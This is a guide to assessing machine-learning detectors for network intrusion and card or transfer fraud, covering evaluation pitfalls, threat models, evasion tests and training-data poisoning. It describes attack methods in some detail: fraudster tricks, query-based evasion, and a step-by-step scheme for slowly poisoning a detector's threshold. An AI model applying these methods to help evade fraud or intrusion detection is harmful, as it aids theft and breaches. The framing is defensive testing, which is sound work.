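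Removing addresses, ports and protocol details stopped three of the four models from detecting DNS beaconing, in which malware hides its signals in ordinary-looking lookups of web addresses. Their recall on these attacks fell from 28% to zero, but their overall scores rose, so only a breakdown by type of attack would reveal the failure. The fourth model had never detected any beaconing.

### Ten common mistakes

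In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues listed ten pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not resemble what the detector will meet in use |
| Inaccurate labels | Some attacks count as legitimate, or the reverse |
| Data snooping | The model trains on information it would not have in practice |
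| Spurious correlations | The model learns artefacts |
| Biased parameter selection | The developer tunes settings or thresholds on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | The developer leaves out simple or existing methods from the comparison |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen figure, such as accuracy, hides failures that matter |
| Base-rate fallacy | The developer ignores how rare attacks are when interpreting the results |
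| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tries the detector under realistic conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | The developer ignores attacks on the model itself |

Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the 30 papers and data snooping in 73%. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, a lab-only evaluation or inappropriate performance measures. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, even though the reviewers looking for them gave authors the benefit of the doubt. All 30 papers had passed peer review at a top conference, a check that most vendors' test reports have not had.

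Comparing a detector with a simple baseline is perhaps the easiest protection on the list. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a detector built from neural networks, with a method that only counts packets in a ten-second window and flags unusual counts. They tested both on a recording of an attack on a network of 12 devices. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets, while the packet counter caught 99.6%. The attack was so obvious that almost any method would have found it, which Kitsune's score alone would not have revealed. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't prove that counting packets is a good way to find intruders.

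### Train on the past, test on the future

A deployed detector can learn only from past data, so a fair test must train it only on data from before the test period. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of breaking this rule, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious.

Drebin, a well-known malware detector, had an F1 of 0.85 under ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. When Drebin was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the four later years, its F1 was 0.47. Malware comes in families of close variants, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of every family in the training data. A detector deployed at the start of 2015 could not have been trained on a family that first appeared in 2016.

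Kan and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The malicious and legitimate examples in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise the model may only learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malicious examples in the test must be close to the real one.

Four years without retraining is a harsh test, and part of the gap comes from the detector becoming less accurate after launch. A bank that retrains every month could train on January to June, test on July, then move both periods forward a month and repeat. It should also use only the labels it had at the time. If a customer disputed a June payment in August, the bank must leave that dispute out of the training data for a model trained on 1 July.

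However, splitting data by time does not guarantee a clean test, because later flows can belong to the same attacks as earlier ones. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used the same corrected data as Campos. Three models trained on the earliest 70% of each attack family caught 96% to 99.8% of the attack flows in the latest 30%. When Zaro instead removed a whole family from training, average recall for that family ranged from 23% to 76% across four models. Those recall figures are for a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alerts a day on the example network. At a false-positive rate low enough for the network's analysts to handle, recall would be no higher and probably much lower.

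Test data can also leak in through smaller steps. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, lists several that splitting the data by time does not prevent, including scaling the features with averages from the whole dataset. Choosing the alert threshold on the test data is also a problem, because nobody knows at launch which threshold will turn out best. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) counts this as leakage, along with picking whichever version of a model does best in the test period.

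### Testing on fraud data

Public fraud data is scarce, so many researchers rely on one dataset of European card payments from two days in September 2013. It contains 284,807 payments, of which 492 are fraudulent. Its publishers replaced most of the original fields with mathematical combinations of them to protect customers, so an outsider cannot tell what most features mean, or whether the bank would have known them at the moment of payment. With only two days of data, researchers also cannot test a model on later months.

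Others use simulated payments. Simulated fraud follows programmed rules, so a high score may only mean that the model has rediscovered them. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Royal Bank of Canada for spotting bad cheques in after-hours deposits, tested on synthetic deposits. The system combines three models, and each model's weight depends on its score on the test set. When the developers changed the pattern of fraud, the combination had an F1 of 83.77%, against 82.77% for one of its models alone. That gap is small enough that using test-set scores to set the weights might explain it.

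The rarity of fraud can lead to another kind of leakage. Many developers use SMOTE, which creates artificial frauds by blending each real one with similar frauds, to give the model more examples to learn from. If they do this before they split the data, blends of the test frauds end up in the training data. The mistake is common enough that *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) deliberately built a card-fraud model with it to show how good the scores could look. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), which examines a dataset of phone company customers, found that using SMOTE at the wrong stage inflated the results, but giving rare cases extra weight at the same stage did not.

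*ERP-RiskBench* (Mishra, 2026) reports that using SMOTE before the split raised the area under the precision-recall curve on the European card data by more than 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence, because the paper also reports p-values as low as 0.008 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five pairs of results, and the lowest value that test can give with five pairs is 0.031.

### Precision-recall or ROC curves

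Developers often summarise a detector with a curve that covers every possible threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

The ROC curve does not reflect the base rate, so it can look excellent for a detector with too many false alarms to be useful. Arp and colleagues give an example with one attack for every 100 legitimate events. A detector that catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate is close to the ideal corner of the ROC plot, but about half of its flags are false. Arp and colleagues recommend the precision-recall curve for rare events because it makes this problem obvious.

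A test with a larger share of attacks than real traffic makes the precision-recall curve look too good. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) tested its models on the real mix of payments and on an artificial mix with equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments. The models looked close to ideal on the artificial mix. The ROC curve doesn't have this weakness and is still useful for comparing detectors at low false-positive rates. A buyer who has already set a limit on the false-positive rate can ask for just the recall at that limit.

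### How many attacks a recall claim needs

Suppose a vendor tests a detector on 20 attacks, catches 19 and claims 95% recall. A detector with a true recall of only 78% would do that well about one time in 20. Catching 95 out of 100 is stronger evidence, but it only supports a claim of about 90%.

To support a claim of at least 95%, the test has to be one that a worse detector would probably fail. If the true recall is 95%, the chance of catching n independent attacks in a row is 0.95 to the power n. This first drops below 5% at n = 59. If the detector misses any attacks, the test has to be larger. The binomial distribution gives these minimums, with the same 5% risk of passing a detector whose recall is below 95%:

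| Attacks missed | Fewest attacks in the test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 5 | 208 |
| 10 | 336 |

Good detectors also often fail small tests. A detector that catches 97% of attacks would catch 59 in a row only about one time in six. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take a test with roughly 650 attacks.

The attacks used to measure a detection rate have to be independent, and public datasets contain too few that are. CIC-IDS2017 has 251,723 denial-of-service records, but they come from five experiments. Detecting all five would support a recall of only 55% on new attacks of this kind. The four datasets that Campos used have between 14 and 36 attack experiments each. Detecting all 36 would support a recall of 92%, so none of the four can support a claim of 95%. Fraud data has the same problem on a smaller scale, since one gang may be behind dozens of payments.

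Measuring false-positive rates also takes large samples. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 67,000 legitimate flows, the network's operator would need to test it on about 201,000 legitimate flows and get no false alarms. The example network produces that many in half an hour, but the sample should cover several weeks, because traffic from one Tuesday morning is poor evidence of how the detector handles nightly backups or the end of the month.

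### A trial on the buyer's own events

A vendor's test data comes from other organizations' networks or customers, so the buyer also has to run the detector in shadow mode on its own events, with the model and threshold fixed beforehand.

Recall is the easier part for a bank to measure. A bank with 1,000 frauds a day collects 28,000 cases in four weeks, though the labels arrive late and are missing for payments that its existing rules block. A network operator might see no real intrusion in that time. Checking a random sample of unflagged flows would hardly help, because if the detector misses 10 flows in 10 million, even a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none of them. The operator therefore has to stage attacks. The testers should vary their tools, machines and hours, because if the vendor later retrains the detector on the results, the detector may learn to recognise the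 testers' laptop rather than the attacks.

The buyer can put the following requests to a developer or vendor.

| Ask for | A good answer |
|---|---|
| The source and date of the test data | Recent data from real operations, or the corrected version of a public dataset |
| The way the developer split the data | Each attack campaign or fraud ring entirely on one side, and all training data older than the test data |
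| The date on which the developer fixed the features, settings and threshold | Before anyone looked at the test results |
| A list of features | No machine addresses or calendar dates, and nothing the detector would not know at the moment of decision |
| The number of independent attacks in the test | At least 59 with no misses for a claim of 95% recall, and more if there were misses |
| Recall for each type of attack | Separate figures with the number of attacks behind each, including types the developer left out of training |
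| Recall at the buyer's own false-positive limit | One figure, with enough legitimate events to measure a rate that low |
| A comparison on the same data | Results for a very simple method and for the buyer's existing rules |
| Results from other organisations | Tests on networks or customers that played no part in training |
| A trial on the buyer's own traffic or payments | At least four weeks in shadow mode, with staged attacks for a network or settled disputes for a bank |

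## Describe the attacker and measure how easily the detector is evaded

The tests so far used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A detector that catches 95% of them may catch a far smaller share once attackers adjust their payments or connections to get past it. The size of the drop depends on what the attackers want, what they know, what they can change and how much they can spend. A threat model is a written statement of these four things. An assessor needs one before ordering an evasion test, because a tester with unlimited knowledge and money can get past almost any detector.

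### Kinds of attack

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks on learning systems by influence, specificity and security violation. An attack is causative if it changes the training data, and exploratory if it looks for weaknesses in the trained model without changing that data. It is targeted if the attacker needs one particular event to pass, and indiscriminate if any event will do. It violates integrity if malicious events pass as normal, and availability if it causes so many errors that the detector becomes unusable. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

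| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, targeted | An intruder finds a way to send one particular database out unnoticed | A rival gets one shop's genuine payments refused |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | A fraudster tries stolen cards until any payment goes through | An intruder sets off thousands of harmless alerts so that analysts stop reading them |
| Causative, targeted | An employee sends small files abroad every night until the detector treats this as normal | False labels teach the bank's model to refuse one shop's customers |
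| Causative, indiscriminate | False labels teach the model to pass some kinds of fraud | False labels make the model so unreliable that the bank switches it off |

Evasion is an exploratory attack on integrity, and poisoning is a causative attack. Nearly all the experiments below concern evasion, but a threat model should also cover attacks on availability. The example network's analysts can read 240 alerts a day, so an intruder who first triggers 240 convincing false alerts can use up that capacity and work undisturbed for the rest of the day.

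*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current reference version of this classification. It sorts attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by goal, and adds privacy as a third goal, for attackers who want to extract information about the training data or the model. It also lists what an attacker might control: the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the events the model scores in use, and queries to the model.

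An attacker's knowledge of the system falls into three grades. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the model uses. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to submit events and see the results.

Researchers use labels such as "black-box" loosely. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviews how security papers describe attackers. It quotes one paper whose black-box attacker has no related data and another whose black-box attacker has ready-made models for the same task. A threat model should therefore spell out what the attacker knows.

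### Threat models for the network and the bank

The next table gives a threat model for one attacker on each of the two example systems. Each organisation would need several threat models, since a dishonest employee at the bank knows and controls far more than a fraudster with a list of card numbers.

| | Intruder on the network | Fraudster at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Copy the 900-megabyte customer database without anyone responding | Buy goods with stolen cards and resell them |
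| Barreno's classification | Exploratory, targeted, integrity | Exploratory, indiscriminate, integrity |
| Can change | The size, timing and destination of the intruder's own connections | The amount, shop and time of a payment, and the settings of the device |
| Cannot change | Other machines' traffic, or the sensor's records | The cardholder's past payments, or the bank's own records |
| Knows | Which product the company uses, but not its threshold | Advice from criminal forums, but not the model |
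| Feedback | None, unless somebody cuts the connection | Approval or refusal of every payment |
| Can spend | Three months of one person's time | 15 euros per stolen card, and 200 cards for experiments |
| Gives up when | Discovery seems likely before the copy is complete | A card earns less than it costs |

Assessors can easily overlook the feedback that attackers get from a detector. A fraudster learns a little about the threshold from every refusal. Barreno and colleagues point out that someone who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen attempts to learn what the system accepts, and they recommend assuming that attackers do know it. An intruder gets no such response from a detector that only alerts analysts, but can buy a copy and test it privately if the vendor ships the same trained model to every customer. An assessor should ask the vendor whether that is possible.

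The last row connects recall to the attacker's decision to continue. If the fraudster resells a 640-euro purchase for half its price, a successful payment brings in 320 euros. Cards cost 15 euros each, so the fraud is profitable if at least about 5% of them work. A detector with 80% recall greatly reduces the bank's losses, but it still misses 20% of fraudulent payments, which is enough for this fraudster to carry on.

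### Changing the numbers or changing the event

Many evasion experiments change a model's input numbers directly. This is reasonable for a photograph, because the numbers are the picture, but a network detector's inputs only describe an event, and the attack must still succeed after the event is changed. For example, a program can lower the "bytes sent" feature from 900 million to 90 million and reduce the detector's score, but this doesn't shrink the database an intruder is trying to steal. The intruder would have to compress it or split it across ten connections, and the number of connections to one server may also be a feature.

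Pierazzi and colleagues set out this distinction in 2020, using Android malware as their example. They called the numbers the feature space and the real objects the problem space. For an attack to count in the problem space, the attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered object must still do its malicious job. It must also look plausible on inspection and survive any cleaning the defender does before scoring. Real changes usually have side effects on other features, which may help the attacker or reveal the attack.

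In fraud detection, the customer's history also limits the attacker. Suppose a cardholder's payments over the past month average 32 euros, so a 640-euro purchase is 20 times the average. The fraudster cannot edit those past payments, so lowering the ratio to five means either spending only 160 euros or first raising the average with other purchases, each of which the detector also scores.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, ran into this problem when they tried standard attack methods on bank transfers. The methods produced aggregated features that no real transfer could produce, because some of the values were inconsistent with each other. In a side experiment, they assumed an insider could write the aggregated features directly into the bank's system. One standard method then succeeded 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1%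 of its attacks also worked against other models.

The victim's transfer history is less of an obstacle to a criminal who can read it. Someone with malware on the victim's computer can look up the past month's transfers and work out how each new transfer will change the aggregated features.

### How criminals get past detectors today

A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change to a model's input would move the score. Using it is the quickest way to find a successful evasion, but an attacker normally needs the model's internals, or a good imitation of the model, to calculate it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely calculate gradients.

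For evidence, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a company whose learned detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which were sent to experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the attackers had used simple, decades-old tricks.

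The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled it completely would not have gone to the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that attackers may be using gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

*Displacing big data* (Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, 2019) provides supporting evidence from criminal forums and earlier studies of online crime. Tutorials told card fraudsters to match the victim's language, time zone and approximate location. People who bought airline tickets with stolen cards learned that one-way flights looked suspicious, so they booked return flights they did not intend to take. Others placed a harmless-looking order, then asked the shop to change the order after the fraud check had finished.

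Some criminals avoided the detector altogether. They bought from small travel agencies that could not afford one, or looked for employees who would explain how a fraud check worked. One forum user posted that a credit reporting company was hiring. Hutchings and colleagues doubted that most criminals could learn enough about a detector, or run enough trials, to attack the model the way researchers do.

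An assessor should therefore start with the methods that take little effort. For the bank, testers should copy the victim's device settings, split purchases, and change orders after approval. If the detector catches these attempts, that is only weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who searches more systematically. Such a search does not require gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever works best.

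### Whether AI makes sophisticated attacks cheap

The argument that attackers stick to simple methods is mostly about cost. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that calculating an adversarial example "is not the expensive part". The main expense is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common trait.

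That was a good reason to expect few such attacks in 2022, but it is weaker now that AI agents can do much of this kind of software work. If a tool that used to take a skilled programmer six months now takes a week of supervision, a criminal group that once had no reason to build it may now have a reason. Expertise is also easier to get. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field, and a capable model can supply some of that knowledge to people who lack it.

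The 2026 evidence supports this argument only weakly. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still considers gradient attacks impractical against network detectors because outsiders cannot see the model or query it freely. It argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are the more realistic threat. Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks, the same three blind spots* describes recent intrusions that involved AI. In one, the attacker used real credentials and ordinary cloud services, so every action looked legitimate. Vectra AI sells intrusion detection and has an interest in the subject, but its account suggests that AI may first speed up old methods.

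Direct measurements of how much AI lowers the cost of evading a particular detector are hard to find. Until they are available, the assessor can estimate the cost of each attack twice, first using a skilled person's wages and then assuming an AI agent does most of the work. If an attack is profitable only with the AI agent, the assessor should treat it as likely in the threat model.

### An early test on bank transfers

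Carminati and colleagues ran one of the more complete evasion experiments on fraud detectors. Its data are old, from 2012 to 2015, but it reports both the amount of money stolen and the attack success rate, which few later studies do.

The researchers had two sets of real transfers from the same banking group, about a million in total. Both sets contained only legitimate transfers, so the researchers added synthetic frauds designed with bank staff. They trained six detectors on the later set. The bank flagged the most suspicious 1% of transfers. The simulated criminal controlled a victim's account, had seen a month of the victim's transfers, and built an imitation of the bank's detector, called an oracle. Before each fraud, the criminal tested possible times and amounts on the oracle and sent only transfers that the oracle did not flag.

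The results below are for a criminal who tried to make five transfers of 15,000 euros from the accounts of each of 320 victims. This criminal knew nothing about the bank's detector and had trained the oracle on the earlier set of transfers.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed in validation | Transfers that evaded detection | Victims with at least one flagged fraud | Money stolen (million euros) |
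|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 4% | 62% | 68% | 8.1 |
| Neural network | 13% | 88% | 22% | 14.0 |
| XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) | 6% | 87% | 26% | 13.4 |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98% | 5% | 16.2 |
| Active learning (retrained on analysts' decisions) | 10% | 84% | 36% | 11.8 |
| Banksealer (in use at the bank) | 89% | 75% | 26% | 11.7 |

Carminati and colleagues summarise their results as evasion rates of 60% to 100%, although a few were lower, down to 45%. Those rates should be read alongside the second column of the table. The random forest missed 4% of ordinary frauds and 62% of evasive ones, so the attack made a large difference. Banksealer missed 75% of evasive frauds, but it also missed 89% of ordinary ones, so its result shows almost nothing about evasion. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of fraud were not identical,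 but an evasion rate is hard to interpret without the miss rate for ordinary frauds.

Partial knowledge of the detector helped the criminal little. When the criminal knew nothing about the random forest, 60% to 63% of transfers evaded it, depending on which of three strategies was used to choose the amounts. The range was 57% to 59% when the criminal had its training data, and 52% to 65% when the criminal knew its features. With full knowledge, the criminal could copy the detector exactly and evade it every time.

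Perfect evasion wasn't always more profitable, though. Against the random forest, the fully informed criminal abandoned about two-thirds of the planned 15,000-euro transfers because the copy of the detector would have flagged them. The criminal stole 7.7 million euros in total, slightly less than the 8.1 million stolen without any knowledge of the detector. With transfers of 2,500 euros, full knowledge raised the total from 0.65 million to 1.58 million.

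These sums are probably too high for a bank that freezes an account at the first flag, because the formula for money stolen counts every transfer that passed, even if the detector had flagged another from the same account. The "black-box" criminal also had a large set of the same bank's old transfers, which would be hard to get.

### Attacks on valid records only

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the rules of a test affect its result by attacking the same models under different rules. It used loan applications, online payments, simulated card payments and the anonymised European card data from 2013.

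In the unconstrained test, a gradient method could change any input by up to 0.1 on a standardised scale. For an ordinary numerical feature, that is a tenth of its standard deviation. The filtered test used the same altered records but discarded those that broke a rule. Many did. A model typically stores the type of card as a row of zeros with a single one, and the gradient method might turn this into a card that is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard. On loans, the monthly instalment has to agree with the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

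instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A loan of 10,000 euros at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332 euros. If an attacker changes the instalment to 320 euros without changing the other values, a simple check can reject the application.

A competent attacker would not submit such a record. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a test that repaired each record after every step of the attack, for instance by recalculating the instalment. A final version also limited the attack to fields that a real applicant or fraudster controls. A borrower can state a different income or loan purpose but cannot edit a credit bureau's files. The table shows how many altered records both were valid and changed the neural network's decision, averaged over three runs.

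| Test | Loan applications | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, then filtered | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired at every step | 2,071 | 93.7 | 17 |
| Repaired, with only the attacker's own fields changed | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13 |

The loan model looks safe in the filtered test, but an attacker who follows the rules can change thousands of its decisions on a test set of roughly 27,000 loans. For online payments, the unconstrained test is the misleading one because it overstates the damage. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.433 to 0.075 in that test, but only to 0.412 when the attacker could change only the permitted fields. Under that restriction, just 4.3 valid records changed the decision, out of about 12,000 payments.

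Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the features each model relies on. The loan model depends heavily on fields that borrowers fill in themselves, whereas the payment model depends more on fields outside the attacker's control. This suggests that the bank can check for this weakness without running an attack, by listing its model's most important features and marking those that a customer can set.

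The result can depend heavily on which fields are chosen for that list. Zeng and colleagues call their list for payments conservative. The forum tutorials show that fraudsters routinely fake locations and device settings, so a bank that assumes those fields are fixed would underestimate how easily its detector can be evaded.

The loan data also concerns default rather than fraud, and the limit of 0.1 is not converted into a cost in euros. A bigger gap for banks is that the repaired attacks were run only on neural networks, because the gradient method does not work on decision trees, which most of the banks in the ECB's workshops use. Zeng and colleagues did attack tree models with a method that needs only the model's outputs, but they did not repair those attacks. On online payments, the neural network did best in the unconstrained test and XGBoost did best after filtering. The two tests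 would therefore lead a bank to choose different models, and neither test represents a competent fraudster.

### Network detectors in 2026

Most recent studies of network detectors alter the features computed from traffic rather than the traffic itself. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used eight methods to alter malicious flow records until a neural network misclassified them, then tested 14 other models on the same records. Average recall across all 15 models fell from 87% to 67%. About half the malicious records in the test that gave 67% were unaltered, so recall on the altered ones must have been lower. Alatawi notes that the study measures how sensitive the models are to changed features and does not establish that anyone could send packets that would produce the altered records.

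In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report a more severe failure in a random forest that had correctly classified 99.98% of flows from a network of smart devices. Its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points when they changed the inputs by a hundredth of a standard deviation. A convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns in its input, kept an accuracy of 95.5%. Raj and colleagues recommend such networks to people who expect attacks.

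That advice goes further than the evidence supports. The features included a flow's identifier and timestamp, which an intruder cannot freely change, and changing every input slightly can produce records that no real connection would generate, such as one with a fraction of a packet. The models also had to name the type of attack, so some of the lost accuracy may come from confusing one type with another, which would still raise an alert, as in Campos's tests.

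The two studies also differ on which models withstand evasion. In Alatawi's tests, recall fell by 32 points for the random forest but only 11 for LightGBM, which is also built from decision trees. Recall fell by 11 points for one neural network and by 35 for the other, which the attacks were designed against. A buyer cannot infer robustness from the type of model and has to test the actual detector.

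For a network detector, measuring evasion means sending real traffic, so there is no doubt that the packets are possible. Testers can try to move a 900-megabyte dummy database out of the accounts department while changing the connection's size, timing and destination. The evasion works if the file arrives intact and no alert about the transfer reaches the analysts' top 240.

### Defences against attackers who know about them

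Developers often respond to these results by adding a defence. Alatawi trained a group of models on altered records as well as ordinary ones, and the average success rate of the attacks fell from 41% to 3%. But the altered records used for training and testing came from the same eight methods, aimed at the same neural network. The result therefore doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

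An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, and many promising defences have failed against such attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and adaptive attacks got around seven of them. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and others used adaptive attacks to get around thirteen more defences from leading conferences.

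Many of the 2018 defences left the weakness in place and only made it harder to find with standard attacks. Suppose a bank rounds every amount to the nearest 50 euros before scoring it. A tiny change in the amount usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard attack that relies on it fails. The developer reports that attacks no longer work, but a fraudster who knows about the rounding can still try 600, 550 and 500 euros, or calculate gradients on a copy of the model without the rounding step.

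The same reasoning explains a result in FraudBench, which tested a defence that pulled extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the mean before scoring. The attack changed values by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it could work without approaching that limit. The defence gave no reliable benefit, and on online payments the area under the precision-recall curve was lower with it. Training on altered records worked better, raising the area from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments and from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans.

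Vassilev and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as part of white-box testing, since the tester must know which defences are in place. Criminals may also learn the design, because employees leave and products get copied, and a defence that works only while it is secret may then suddenly stop working. The assessor can test the detector both with and without the design documents. If the detector does well only when the tester lacks them, its protection depends on secrecy, and the organisation should decide how long it expects the secret to last.

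An adaptive test also needs time for the testers to fail and try again. If they stop after one prepared attack is blocked, they have shown only that the defence stops that attack. The contract should state how many days they have and what they may read, and the report should list what they tried. Even then, a failed attempt only shows that these testers did not succeed with these resources. A mathematical guarantee would be stronger, where one is available.

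### What an evasion test should report

An attacker's success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. This is usually measured as a query budget, the number of events the attacker may submit while searching for one that passes. The budget could be the 200 cards in the threat model for the bank, while for the network it might be zero, or unlimited if intruders can buy the product. Budgets from laboratory studies may not apply to deployed systems. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries on image classifiers. It found the attacks less effective against real cloud services.

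Queries are also only part of the effort an attack takes. In the phishing contest, Apruzzese and colleagues found that the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-place team's approach. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. A test report should give the hours, skills and money that each successful attack took.

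Changes that help an attack evade the detector may also reduce what the attacker gains from it. The table continues the fraudster example, using invented pass rates and assuming that the fraudster makes one purchase per card and resells the goods for half their price.

| Size of payment | Share that passes | Average resale income per card | Profit after paying 15 euros for the card |
|---|---|---|---|
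| 640 euros | 20% | 64 euros | 49 euros |
| 250 euros | 60% | 75 euros | 60 euros |
| 60 euros | 90% | 27 euros | 12 euros |

A test that searched only for the highest evasion rate would report 60-euro payments, which evade detection 90% of the time. The fraudster would choose 250 euros, which is also the worst amount for the bank. If finding that amount used up 200 cards that earned nothing, the search cost 3,000 euros. Payments of 250 euros earn 11 euros more per card than payments of 640 euros, so the fraudster recovers the cost after about 270 more cards. If the bank changes the model before then, the fraudster loses money on the search.

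Evading the detector mainly slows the intruder down. Sending 10 megabytes a night might avoid every alert, but copying the database would then take 90 days, giving the company that long to find the malware some other way.

The report should also record whether another control stopped the event. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as four layers that mix learned models with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale and few events reach the last, but an attacker has to get through all four. Testing only the model would make such a system look weaker than it is, though the other layers add protection only if they catch events that the model misses.

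Suppose the electronics shop runs its own fraud check, which stops half of the payments that the bank's detector passes. The fraudster's profit from a 250-euro payment falls from 60 euros to 22.50, but the fraud is still profitable. If the bank's readiness criterion is that no pattern of payments may earn more than the card costs, its detector fails. To meet the criterion at that amount, the detector would have to pass at most 24% of the fraudster's payments instead of 60%.

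## Protect the training data, the labels and supplied models

When a fraudster's payment gets past a bank's detector and the cardholder never disputes it, the bank records it as legitimate. The next time the bank retrains the detector, that record becomes an example of a normal payment. The fraudster has tampered with the training data without breaking into the bank's systems.

### Where an attacker can enter

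Retraining forms a loop in which the detector scores an event, the organisation acts on the score, the outcome becomes a label, and the labelled event helps train the next version. Attackers can reach this loop at several points.

| Material for the next version | How an attacker can contaminate it |
|---|---|
| Traffic that raised no alert | An intruder sends harmless but unusual traffic until the detector treats it as normal |
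| Payments that passed | A fraudster keeps the amounts low enough that neither the detector nor the cardholder notices |
| Customer disputes | A rival buys from a shop with many cards and disputes every payment, so the model learns to refuse the shop's customers |
| Investigators' decisions | A dishonest employee marks real frauds as false alarms |
| Shared threat feeds and jointly trained models | One participant submits false reports |
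| Bought models and updates | Somebody at the supplier, or at one of its data sources, plants a backdoor |

F-Secure's *poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes how one participant could corrupt a shared detector that looks for unusual combinations of one program launching another. The participant reports many rare launches unrelated to the planned attack. Their low scores pull down the cut-off below which a launch counts as anomalous, so the detector may no longer flag the real attack.

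Some detectors learn continually and keep a store of old examples, which they train on again at every update. According to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), an attacker who flips a label in this store affects every later update.

### How slow contamination changes what counts as normal

Suppose a detector limits how much data each computer may send abroad in a night, and sets the limit 20% above the highest nightly total in its training data. The accounts computer has never sent more than 50 megabytes in a night, so its limit is 60. An intruder who controls the computer, but has not yet found the customer database, sends enough junk data to bring the total to just under 60. This triggers no alert, so the detector treats the night as normal, and retraining raises the limit to about 72. If the intruder repeats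 this before each retraining, anyone who investigates will find only junk data, but after 15 retrainings the limit will be above 900 megabytes, enough for the intruder to send out the whole database in one night.

The classic demonstration is from 2008. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector using data from Abilene, a research network with 12 sites. The detector relied on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a set of measurements. Here the measurements were traffic volumes on 54 links, averaged over five-minute intervals, and the detector kept four patterns. If y is the list of volumes in one interval and ŷ is the closest match that the four patterns can produce, the detector raises an alarm when

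‖y − ŷ‖² > threshold

A denial-of-service flood adds traffic along one route through the network. The patterns normally cannot reproduce this, so the difference is large.

The simulated attacker controlled one site and sent widely varying amounts of extra traffic along the same route during the training week. PCA captures the largest variations in traffic, so the learned patterns shifted towards that route. When the attacker flooded the route a week later, the model's estimate ŷ was closer to the observed traffic y, and an alarm was less likely. The detector missed 4% of floods after training on clean data, and 24% when the attacker had added 10% to the traffic on the poisoned links. An attacker who raised the volume by only 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of evading detection.

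### The Milan experiment on bank transfers

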